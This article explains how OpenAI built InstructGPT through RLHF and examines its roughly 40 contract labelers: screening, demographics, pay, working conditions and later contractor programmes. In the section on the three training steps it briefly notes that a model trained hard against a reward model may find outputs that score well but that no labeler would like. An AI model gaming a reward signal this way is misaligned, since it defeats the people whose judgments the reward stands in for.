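# The InstructGPT labeling campaign and its contractor workforce

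## What the labelers' work was for

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by giving its earlier model GPT-3 further training on the work of paid contractors. OpenAI found about 40 of these contractors, whom it called labelers, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. They wrote example answers, ranked answers that models had written, and rated those answers on a fixed list of properties. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the main account of the campaign. According to the paper, InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in its training on human data.

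### Why GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and it writes by picking one token after another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the model's training data as filtered web pages, two collections of online books and the English-language Wikipedia. The largest version has 175 billion parameters ("175B"), the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Throughout training, the model predicted the next token, and the training program adjusted the parameters to make the token actually in the text slightly more probable.

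Training a model to continue text does not teach it to treat a request differently from any other text. The prompt, which is the text a user gives the model, serves as the opening of a document, and the output is the model's likely continuation of it. Web pages that contain one homework question tend to contain several, so the model may continue a question with a list of further questions, which is useless to a user who wants an answer.

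In *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the 2022 post that announced InstructGPT, OpenAI attributed GPT-3's failings partly to the model's training in predicting the next word. OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it replied with more requests of the same kind, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Ouyang and colleagues give two more examples. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, also in French. Asked about the purpose of a list in some computer code, it produced four multiple-choice options, as an exam paper might, but no answer.

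The researchers picked these prompts to make a point, but they did not pick among the outputs. They note that GPT-3 answers the question about the code about half the time. So GPT-3 had at least part of the ability, but users lacked a reliable way to draw on it.

One way to get a useful answer from the original models was to write the prompt so that the wanted answer was also the most likely continuation. In few-shot prompting, the user puts several worked examples of a task before the real question, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, and the model continues the pattern. This helped a good deal, but users had to write the prompts and examples themselves. Long Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's first author, said in a talk that getting the original models to a commercially acceptable level of reliability took a surprising amount of effort and was sometimes impossible (Andresen 2022,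 *OpenAI's InstructGPT*).

Ouyang and colleagues call the next-word objective "misaligned" because it differs from what users want, which is for the model to follow their instructions helpfully and safely. They add that making a model bigger does not in itself close this gap. That seems right, since a better predictor of web text may just write a more convincing exam paper instead of following the instruction.

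Closing the gap requires some measure of whether an output is what the user wanted. A program can check a sum or a spelling test, but no program of the time could check whether a story was good or an email suitably polite. OpenAI said it used people because the qualities it cared about were subjective and complex, and simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them.

### The three steps

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train language models to summarize text. The InstructGPT team applied it to a far wider range of requests. Strictly, RLHF covers the second and third steps below, and the first step prepares the model for them.

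For each demonstration, a labeler read a prompt and wrote a good answer to it. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 further on the prompts and demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model was still learning to predict text, but the text now consisted of requests followed by attempts to fulfil them, so it learned to continue a request with an answer like the labelers'.

**Rankings and a reward model.** In this step, the labelers judge outputs instead of writing them. For each prompt, a labeler ranks between four and nine outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. Most of these outputs came from models that had been through the first step. Each ranking is broken down into comparisons, which are pairs of outputs with the preferred one marked. OpenAI uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number.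 Training pushes the number for the preferred output above the number for the other one, so the reward model learns to predict which output a labeler would choose. It can then score outputs that no labeler has read.

**Reinforcement learning against the reward model.** The third step needs no new human labels. The training program draws a prompt, the SFT model writes an output, and the reward model scores it. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the SFT model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The program repeats this over many prompts. The labelers' preferences influence this step only through the reward model.

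A stand-in can be wrong, and a model that trains hard against it may find outputs that score well and that no labeler would like. The objective therefore contains more than the score. In the notation of Ouyang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the third step maximizes

$$E\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

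In the first bracket, *x* is a prompt, *y* an output and *r* the reward model's score. The fraction is the probability of that output under the model in training (RL) divided by its probability under the SFT model from the first step. If training has made an output ten times more likely, the penalty on it is β times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β. A larger β keeps the model closer to what it learned from the demonstrations. In the last term, *x* is a passage of GPT-3's original training text, and γ sets how much weight training gives to still predicting such text well. The team added this term because the reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and adding it reversed most of that decline. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means the models trained with this term unless otherwise stated.

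Before the third step, the researchers also shifted the reward model's scale so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average. A positive score therefore means that the reward model rates an output above the average demonstration. Unlike imitation, the third step rewards a model for producing answers that score higher than the ones it copied.

Rounded to the nearest thousand, the training data came to this:

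| Step | What labelers supplied | Prompts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | 13,000 | SFT model |
| Reward modeling | Rankings of 4 to 9 outputs | 33,000 | Reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | No labels | 31,000 | InstructGPT |

Labelers wrote some of the prompts in the first two rows, while those in the last row all came from OpenAI's customers. Labelers made more comparisons than the second row shows, since ranking nine outputs compares 36 pairs.

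Training the 175B InstructGPT by reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second. These figures leave out the labelers' hours. OpenAI concluded that so little training could not have taught the model much that was new, and described the method as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do.

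### Dates

The paper dates from 2022, but much of the labeling is older. Ouyang recalled that the group was already pursuing the research before OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. Ouyang also recalled that a colleague proposed a friendlier way of using the models when the company was about to launch its API, which lets customers send text to its models. The first InstructGPT model went into beta on the API in January 2021. OpenAI had given it only supervised fine-tuning, on prompts that labelers had made up, so labelers must have been at work before then. Customers who tried this model supplied most of the prompts for the later rounds. By November 2021 OpenAI (2021) was listing its "Instruct Series" among the past year's improvements to the API.

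OpenAI announced the results on 27 January 2022 and made InstructGPT models the default on its API. The team posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 4 March and presented a revised version late that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

The models released to customers differed slightly from those in the paper. According to a footnote in the announcement, they were trained on the same human data with a "slightly different" method. VentureBeat (2022), quoting a post by Scale AI, later reported that one of them, text-davinci-002, was trained by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and high-scoring model outputs. The labelers' work therefore reached the public partly through a model trained without the third step, and the paper's results do not measure the performance of the released models.

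OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same week as the conference. OpenAI (2022) called it a "sibling model" to InstructGPT. It went through the same kind of training, and its data included the InstructGPT dataset, converted to dialogue. OpenAI withdrew the InstructGPT models on 4 January 2024.

InstructGPT's three-step recipe is also dated. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as the standard method of ChatGPT's early days. He also describes a later open recipe, Tülu 3, that starts from about a million mostly machine-written examples, compared with InstructGPT's some ten thousand mostly human-written ones. Many developers now also use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes this from RLHF, where the judge is a model of people's preferences instead of a program. Lambert and Timbers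 (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, report that by 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

### What the labelers preferred

To test the result, labelers compared outputs from different models on prompts from customers whose text was not used in training. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT's outputs to the 175B GPT-3's outputs 85 ± 3% of the time (95% confidence interval), and to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71 ± 4% of the time.

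Two of the researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, each spent an hour looking for a few-shot prompt that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. The team used Almeida's because it earned the best score from the reward model. The prompt was therefore selected, indirectly, to please labelers, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT about seven times in ten.

In the result that drew most notice, labelers preferred outputs from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175B GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues' chart shows this a little indirectly, by giving how often each model beat a common opponent, the 175B SFT model. The chart also helps to separate the effects of the labelers' two kinds of training work, writing demonstrations and ranking outputs. Plain GPT-3 did worst, and few-shot prompting improved it. Fine-tuning on demonstrations did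 better again, and the models also trained against the reward model did best, so both the writing and the ranking seem to have helped.

To test whether any large set of instructions would have done as well, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. According to the researchers, this is because public collections favor tasks with answers a computer can mark, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. Because the prompts differed as well as the labels, the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the labelers.

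The researchers note that the main test may have been unfair to GPT-3. Customers had written the test prompts for an InstructGPT model, in a style that may not have suited GPT-3. The team therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

Every percentage above is also limited because it counts only labelers' judgments. The people who judged InstructGPT came largely from the group whose preferences it was trained to satisfy, although a separate set of labelers who had produced no training data favored it at about the same rate. None of them had written the customers' prompts, so they had to infer from the text alone what each customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's reading could differ from what the user meant. The 85% is the rate at which a few dozen contractors, working from OpenAI's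 instructions, preferred one model's answers to another's. How well it applies to other people depends on who those contractors were and how OpenAI chose them.

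## Choosing the labelers: the screening test

OpenAI hired about 40 labelers from a larger pool of Upwork and Scale AI candidates, largely based on a screening test. Some prompts touched on controversial or upsetting subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted labelers who could spot potentially harmful outputs and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. The training labelers, whose work went into the models, had to pass the test, but the held-out labelers, who came from the same two companies, did not take it.

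### The four criteria

**Flagging sensitive text.** The researchers assembled a set of prompts and outputs and marked the sensitive ones. Candidates marked the same texts, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' marks matched their own. "Sensitive" meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political and judgmental text as well as toxic, sexual or violent text. Candidates could therefore flag a text without judging it unacceptable.

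A raw percentage of matches is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of texts. If a fifth of them were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would have agreed with the researchers 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. OpenAI used the raw percentage and did not publish the share of sensitive texts.

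**Ranking outputs.** In the part of the test most like the job itself, candidates followed detailed instructions to rank several model outputs for each of a set of customer prompts by overall quality. The researchers compared these rankings with their own.

**Writing demonstrations for sensitive prompts.** The researchers wrote a small set of prompts that called for nuanced replies, scored each candidate's answers from 1 to 7, and averaged the scores. This was the only part of the test that showed whether a candidate could write a good answer rather than just recognize one.

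OpenAI asked candidates, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" It wanted a team that could, between them, recognize sensitive content about many kinds of people. Ouyang and colleagues write that they could not select people for their varied backgrounds because hiring by demographic criteria was ruled out "for legal reasons", though they do not name the law.

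The researchers set "soft" cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on comparisons and an average of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. A candidate just below one of these could presumably still get in. Because the question about groups had no cutoff and no right answer, they made the final choice subjectively, weighing all four criteria together.

The researchers chose the labelers using an anonymized version of the data. Without names, it is harder to favor a candidate you have enjoyed working with or to guess someone's ethnicity. The anonymity was probably incomplete, though, because candidates were asked which groups they knew well, and people are likely to mention their own.

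Three of the four criteria concerned sensitive content, yet labelers later marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as containing any. OpenAI was screening mainly for a skill that labelers would not need for most prompts. That is defensible if mistakes on sensitive prompts do the most damage, but it left OpenAI with only the ranking test to assess whether a candidate could judge ordinary work such as a product description or a list of ideas.

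### How much a 75% cutoff can tell

Ouyang and colleagues don't report the length of the test or the size of the pool, and how useful the cutoffs are depends on both. If the test is short, many candidates will pass or fail by luck.

Suppose that the ranking test contained 100 comparisons, that each was an independent chance to agree or disagree, and that OpenAI applied the cutoff strictly. A candidate who would agree with the researchers on a fraction *p* of all such comparisons then passes with probability

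$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=75}^{100}\binom{100}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{100-k}$$

A candidate whose true agreement is 73%, slightly below the cutoff, passes about 37% of the time, while one at 80% passes about 91% of the time. If the pool held equal numbers of each, nearly three in ten of those who passed would have true agreement below the cutoff. A test of 400 comparisons would pass the weaker candidate about 20% of the time and the stronger one more than 99% of the time.

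The screening test was probably less reliable than its number of comparisons suggests, because comparisons from the same ranking are not independent. Three rankings of nine outputs each would supply more than 100 comparisons, and a candidate who misread one of the three prompts could get up to a third of those comparisons wrong.

A score of 73% is also reasonable, since researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. If the screening comparisons were equally hard, a typical researcher would have failed a 100-comparison test scored against a colleague's answers more often than not. The researchers may have chosen clearer cases for the screening, but either way a soft cutoff makes more sense here than a strict one.

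### What self-report can and cannot replace

OpenAI had good reason to care who judged sensitive text. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), published a few months before the InstructGPT paper, cites many earlier studies linking people's race, gender and political leaning to how readily they notice harmful speech.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a case where Black and White raters differed widely. A person suggested to a chatbot that they look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the person returned. Of 25 White raters in the United States, 36% called the exchange unsafe, compared with 70% of 23 Black raters. The researchers picked this exchange as an illustration and the groups are small, but a team with no Black members might have judged it safe.

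OpenAI's question relies on people being able to recognize what would offend a group they don't belong to. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested a very similar ability in *ModelCitizens*. They had 828 people in the United States rate whether social media posts would be toxic to the group each post was about. Half the ratings of each post came from members of that group and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders saw more toxicity than members did in posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but less in posts about Asians, so telling outsiders to be more cautious would not fix the problem.

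Political groups have the same difficulty. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues asked Democrats, Republicans and Independents how offensive they found comments on news videos, and how offensive the other two groups would find them. Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups' answers, but Democrats and Independents were also poor at predicting how Republicans would answer.

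Neither experiment selected outsiders who said they knew the group well, and such people may do better. Someone who grew up among Muslims without being one may know which remarks offend. A self-report question can pick up this knowledge, which a demographic form would miss. But Ouyang and colleagues don't report checking the answers, and candidates competing for paid work have a reason to claim more than they know.

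Hiring by demographic group would have been a weaker remedy than it sounds, too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split a person's judgment of a text into three parts:

$$y=c+\delta+\varepsilon$$

Here *c* is how a broad population would see the text, *δ* is the typical shift among people with the rater's demographic profile, and *ε* is the remainder specific to the individual. In the three datasets studied, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labeled the same text. Overall, pairs of raters agreed 63–71% of the time, and coming from the same group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

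One member of a group is therefore a poor guide to what the group thinks. Averaging over *n* people reduces the variance of the individual part from σ² to σ²/*n* but leaves the shift they share unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that demographic information improved models' predictions of group judgments more than their predictions of individual ones. On any one InstructGPT comparison, the labeler's background probably mattered less than the labeler's own taste. Over the whole dataset, the tastes of 40 people partly cancel out, leaving any leaning that most of them share.

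It is also unclear which traits a recruiter should look for. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that people over 60 tended to see more offense than middle-aged people, but it found no significant difference between men and women, though some earlier studies had suggested one. In *Who and What?* (2026), only two characteristics of the raters predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of the data: whether the rater was fine with seeing the item, and whether the rater thought it should be removed. The link is unsurprising because both are so close to a toxicity rating, but it suggests that a recruiter learns more from people's reactions to actual texts than from their identity or general attitudes.

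By that standard, OpenAI's flagging test was better than its question about groups. The test's weakness was that it used the researchers' own flags as the answer key.

### Should labelers have to agree with the researchers?

Requiring agreement helps the reward model learn, because two labelers who apply opposite standards to similar outputs push its scores in opposite directions and teach it little. OpenAI also had a practical reason to screen strictly. To save money, it had most comparisons labeled by only one person, so there was usually no second opinion to expose a careless or confused labeler later.

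Entry tests of this kind remain common. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a project on sentiment during Bangladesh's July uprising, required annotators to reach a kappa of at least 0.65, and all 14 did, scoring from 0.66 to 0.81. On a task with two equally common answers, that threshold corresponds to 82.5% raw agreement. OpenAI's 75% on comparisons corresponds to a kappa of 0.5, so its bar was not especially high. Meta also tested candidate annotators for Llama 2 in several stages, including checks on whether they shared Meta's criteria for quality and followed its guidelines on sensitive topics, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI companies have published about their labeling.

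People who disagree with the researchers are not always wrong. For *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert reviewed a sample of labels that only a minority of annotators had chosen, and judged 69% of them in one dataset and 76% in another to be valid points of view. One expert's opinion is weak evidence for the exact percentages, but even if they are quite inaccurate, a filter that treats every minority answer as an error discards many reasonable judgments.

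Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, looked at what such filters do to a dataset. They took two sets of subjective ratings in which the original researchers had already identified the spammers, meaning people who answered without trying. They then removed the raters who scored lowest by standard methods, one of which was average agreement with the other raters. The filters often removed sincere dissenters and kept spammers. Most spammers looked like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, which can earn a fairly high agreement score when that answer is popular. Fleisig and colleagues concluded that it was best to remove fewer than 5% of raters.

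OpenAI's test, by contrast, came before the work, measured agreement with researchers instead of other raters, and assessed skill as well as effort. But the 5% figure still shows why the missing pool size matters. To turn away fewer than 5% of candidates, OpenAI would have had to pick its 40 labelers from a pool of no more than 42. If it picked them from several hundred, it could have excluded far more people who understood the task but saw it differently.

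Candidates may also hide their disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, describes workers who give the answers they think the client wants because they fear losing money. Candidates for OpenAI's job had good reason to do the same. A high score might then show skill at guessing what an AI researcher would find offensive, which is somewhat useful but is not the same as sensitivity to different groups.

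High agreement can even hide a mistake. In the experiment by Weerasooriya and colleagues, Democrats and Independents predicted what would offend Republicans. They agreed with each other more than any other pair of groups predicting for a third, but both were very inaccurate. If researchers from those two groups had written the answer key, the raters who shared their misconceptions would have scored best.

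Anthropic screened workers less strictly for an early dataset. It favored the most prolific workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and, Chalkidis reports, did not filter them by agreement, hoping to benefit from diverse views. Comparing the two methods directly is no longer possible for recent models, because their developers have published little or nothing about how they choose labelers.

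Whether agreement is a fair test depends on the question. If a customer asks for two paragraphs and gets five, a candidate who prefers the five has probably misread the instructions, and OpenAI lost nothing by rejecting that person. But people could reasonably disagree with the researchers about whether a joke about a religion is likely to hurt, and the flagging test applied the same 75% standard to such questions. The gain in consistency is also hard to see in the results, since the unscreened held-out labelers later agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened ones did.

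### Why the team was small

Ouyang and colleagues kept the team to about 40 people because a small group working full-time is easier to talk to. They trained the labelers on the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. This was a sensible way to run work full of borderline cases, because a labeler unsure whether to reward a blunt but correct answer could ask, and everyone else could read the reply. Few labelers would have read these replies if the work had been spread across a thousand people each doing an hour a week.

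Choosing a small, screened team limited its breadth, and the researchers acknowledge that the group was "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. The labelers mostly spoke English, for example. Even a random draw of 40 people would have about a 45% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population, and OpenAI did not choose its labelers at random. A small team also gives each member a lot of influence. If the labelers had divided the ranking evenly, each would have ranked the outputs for about 800 of the reward model's 33,000 training prompts, mostly with no second labeler's rankings to balance their own.

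Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, it may be right to give more weight to labelers from that group. They could hardly have done this with their own data, because they had few labelers and the only demographic information they describe collecting came from a voluntary, anonymous survey.

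## Employing the labelers: who they were, pay and conditions

Most of what Ouyang and colleagues published about the labelers themselves comes from two voluntary surveys, one on demographics and one on job satisfaction. Nineteen labelers replied, a little under half of the team.

### Who answered

The respondents were mostly young and well educated. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and only one was over 54. Seven had a master's degree, ten an undergraduate degree and two a high school diploma. Nine identified as male, eight as female and one as nonbinary or other, and one person seems to have skipped the question.

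Someone seems to have skipped the question on nationality too. Ouyang and colleagues give 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, and 5% each for Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean. Four people out of 19 would be 21%, and three would be 16%. Out of 18 they come to 22% and 17%, and four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and seven others make exactly 18. (One person in 18 is 5.6%, which the researchers print as 5%.)

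The paper's summary of these figures misleadingly describes the labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. Americans and Filipinos together make up only seven of the 18. The description is true only if the four Bangladeshis count as Southeast Asian, but Bangladesh is in South Asia.

The question about ethnicity probably caused the confusion. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and ten of the 19 chose "Southeast Asian". The Philippines is the only Southeast Asian country among the listed nationalities, so at least five of the ten were nationals of countries outside the region, even if the person who skipped the nationality question came from there. Some may have been Americans or Canadians with family from Southeast Asia, but more likely most were the Bangladeshis and the Indian, because the published list of ethnicities has no South Asian entry. South Asian was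 probably never an option, since the list includes two groups that nobody chose, which suggests that the researchers did not drop empty categories. The paper's summary leaves out South Asia, which supplied at least five respondents, one more than the Philippines.

The labelers who didn't reply are a bigger problem. If *k* of the *n* respondents in a team of *N* gave some answer, the share of the whole team to whom it applies lies between

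$$\frac{k}{N}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{k+(N-n)}{N}$$

Fourteen respondents were under 35. If the team had 40 labelers, the share who were that young could be anywhere from 35%, if none of the labelers who didn't reply were under 35, to 87.5%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires assuming that the labelers who replied resembled those who didn't, and Ouyang and colleagues give no evidence on that. They could have compared the respondents with the whole team on something OpenAI already knew, such as how many came through each vendor.

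### What they thought of the job

Converted from percentages into people, the satisfaction survey came out like this:

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The instructions made the task clear | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The task was repetitive | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| The pay was fair | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
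| Overall, I'm glad I did this task | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

No respondent strongly disagreed with any of the survey statements. The paper reports that 89.5% thought the pay was fair, 31.6% found the work repetitive, and none regretted doing it. Respondents also said they appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers were, which fits the decision to keep the team small.

The survey's only unflattering statement was that the work was repetitive, and respondents split over it almost evenly. This makes the survey more credible, because it shows that they did not simply agree with every statement or hide every complaint.

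Still, OpenAI ran the survey, and contractors who hope for more work have a reason to be polite to their client. Anonymity may not have reassured them much, because the team was small and the researchers talked with it regularly. Only one respondent was Zimbabwean and only one was over 54, so if OpenAI put the two surveys on one form, it could probably have guessed who wrote some of the replies. Labelers who disliked the job may also have left before the survey or ignored it. In a 40-person team, 17 satisfied respondents mean that between 42.5% and 95% thought the pay was fair, depending on the views of those who didn't respond.

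"Fair" is also hard to interpret without knowing the wage. People judge pay against the other work they could get, so an hourly rate that seems ordinary in Kansas City may seem generous in Dhaka. The respondents came from at least ten countries, but the researchers did not break down the answers by nationality. The published questions also do not cover job security, benefits, or how labelers coped with upsetting text.

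### What OpenAI left out

One item on the NeurIPS checklist at the end of the paper is whether it includes the estimated hourly wage of participants and the total spent on paying them. Ouyang and colleagues answered "No", adding that the appendix contains "lots of information about labelers", including the satisfaction survey. The survey is a poor substitute for those figures because it records how 19 people felt about their pay, not how much they earned.

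The missing figures would have helped readers judge whether the pay was fair. Readers could also have divided the total by the hourly wage to get a rough number of hours, then estimated how long labelers had for each demonstration or ranking. With 20 minutes to compare nine answers, a labeler can check facts that they would have to take on trust if they had only three minutes.

The InstructGPT researchers write that collecting the data and running the training cost "a fraction of what was spent to train GPT-3", and they conclude that making existing models follow instructions was a better investment than training larger ones. They give figures for computing but not for labor. Their cost claim is very plausible for a team of 40 labelers, but readers cannot check the labor cost from the paper. The labor budget was tight enough that most comparisons had only one labeler.

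The team also answered "No" when the checklist asked whether it had described any risks to participants, with links to approval by an institutional review board (a committee that checks the ethics of research on people), "if applicable". The answer concerns only what the paper describes, so a board may still have reviewed the work. But the team apparently considered the question relevant, because it could have answered "N/A", as it did for questions about mathematical proofs.

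The work could expose labelers to upsetting text. In one test, they rated the toxicity of continuations of some 1,700 sentence openings. Three models each continued every opening twice, once with an instruction to be respectful and once without, producing about 10,000 outputs. OpenAI deliberately chose more toxic openings than researchers usually take from the same collection, and its instructions warned that they might contain explicit sexual or violent content. Labelers could skip customers' prompts that were very unclear or that needed expertise they lacked. Ouyang and colleagues do not mention a right to skip upsetting prompts, or any counseling.

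### What contractors have said about pay

The closest thing to a published wage comes from NBC News interviews with two contractors in 2023. According to TechSpot's report on those interviews, Alexej Savreux, a 34-year-old in Kansas City, earned "$15 per hour and up", with no benefits, for improving tools like ChatGPT. The job had helped him out of homelessness. He also said that "without labelers, you have no ChatGPT." Jatin Kumar, a computer science graduate in Texas, valued the chance to watch the technology develop and contribute to it.

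Savreux is also among the labelers whom Ouyang and colleagues thank by name in the NeurIPS version, but Kumar is not. At least one InstructGPT labeler has therefore spoken publicly and positively about working for OpenAI. The list has 40 entries but repeats one name, so it credits 39 people, close to the size of the team.

In 2023, when OpenAI was using over 1,000 contractors, Savreux put pay at $15 an hour but did not tie the figure to the earlier InstructGPT project, so it does not establish what those labelers earned. TechSpot places the 2023 contractors in the United States, Latin America and Eastern Europe, whereas the two largest nationalities in the InstructGPT survey were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

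Pay can vary greatly by location. Dzieza (2023), in *AI Is a Lot of Work*, a feature for *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*, reported on pay at Remotasks, the platform through which Scale AI recruits many of its workers. Annotators in the United States generally earned $10 to $25 an hour. In Kenya, pay had started at about $5 to $10 an hour and fallen to between $1 and $3 by early 2023. Scale AI said that it considered the local cost of living and the skills a project required when setting pay. Former employees said that pay also depended on the number of available workers and how urgently the client needed the work.

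Ouyang and colleagues do not say whether the labelers from Scale AI came through Remotasks or whether everyone on the team earned the same rate, so two people ranking the same outputs could have been paid very different wages. OpenAI did not comment when Dzieza asked how many people annotated for its models, where they lived and what they earned.

Dzieza also met a Remotasks worker in Nairobi, identified as Victor, whose instructions for one task were nearly identical to OpenAI's. Dzieza inferred that Victor had probably been training ChatGPT without knowing it, for about $3 an hour. If so, some people doing similar work to Savreux earned a fifth as much. The InstructGPT labelers had a chat room with the researchers and were named in print, whereas Victor expected that nobody would recognize the work he and his colleagues had done.

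### The Kenyan workers at Sama

The workers in Kenya often mentioned in accounts of OpenAI's labor, who earned less than $2 an hour, had a different employer from the InstructGPT labelers and did a different job. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a *Time* investigation, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI contracted the outsourcing company Sama to label passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for toxic text, which it later added to ChatGPT. It said the work also helped it remove toxic material from training data.

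Sama's employees sorted passages into categories of harm, whereas the InstructGPT labelers wrote answers and ranked outputs. OpenAI started sending text to Sama in November 2021, ten months after the first InstructGPT model went into beta. The two groups are easy to confuse because both did work for OpenAI and were about the same size, with around three dozen people at Sama. None of the 18 labelers who gave their nationality in OpenAI's survey was Kenyan, but this is weak evidence that the groups were separate, because half the team did not reply.

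Perrigo worked from payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. Workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, and said that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

All four workers said the texts had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading about the abuse of an animal in front of a child. They called the counseling rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Sama ended the contracts eight months early, so its staff no longer had to read the texts, but most of them lost a monthly bonus of about $70 and some lost their jobs.

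OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It had understood that workers could see a counselor alone and refuse work without penalty, and that their exposure would be limited. If the workers' account is right, OpenAI was badly misinformed about conditions at Sama. OpenAI also worked with some InstructGPT labelers through an intermediary, though its researchers were in direct contact with that team. A client's hourly rate can be several times the worker's wage, so labelers' pay can't be determined from OpenAI's total spending on InstructGPT labeling alone.

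### OpenAI's contractors in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI now also buys work that needs professional experience. For example, Business Insider reported in April 2026 that Project Stagecraft involves 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, 75 to 100 times as many as the InstructGPT team. They use their own industry experience to invent a "job persona", then write prompts as if asking a colleague to do real work, in fields from livestock farming to flying airliners (Digital Today summarizes the report). They earn at least $50 an hour through the data-labeling startup Handshake AI, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). Handshake AI reviews each submission twice and OpenAI reviews it a third time, whereas most InstructGPT comparisons came from a single labeler.

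Other specialists earn more. For Project Mercury, OpenAI paid over 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models, according to *OpenAI Is Paying Ex-Investment Bankers $150 an Hour to Train Its AI* (Shibu, 2025). *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters across the industry were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour by October 2026. OpenAI has described its expert trainers' pay as "more than competitive in the industry", without giving a figure.

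The high rates go to workers with scarce expertise, and general labeling can still pay what Savreux reported. Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary whose clients apparently include OpenAI, offered a new worker in Britain $15 an hour in December 2024. The case comes from AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with people working for Outlier and its competitors.

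Many of the people taking the specialist jobs have lost jobs or failed to find other work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, along with employees earning extra money after hours. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) reported that Outlier has also recruited journalists.

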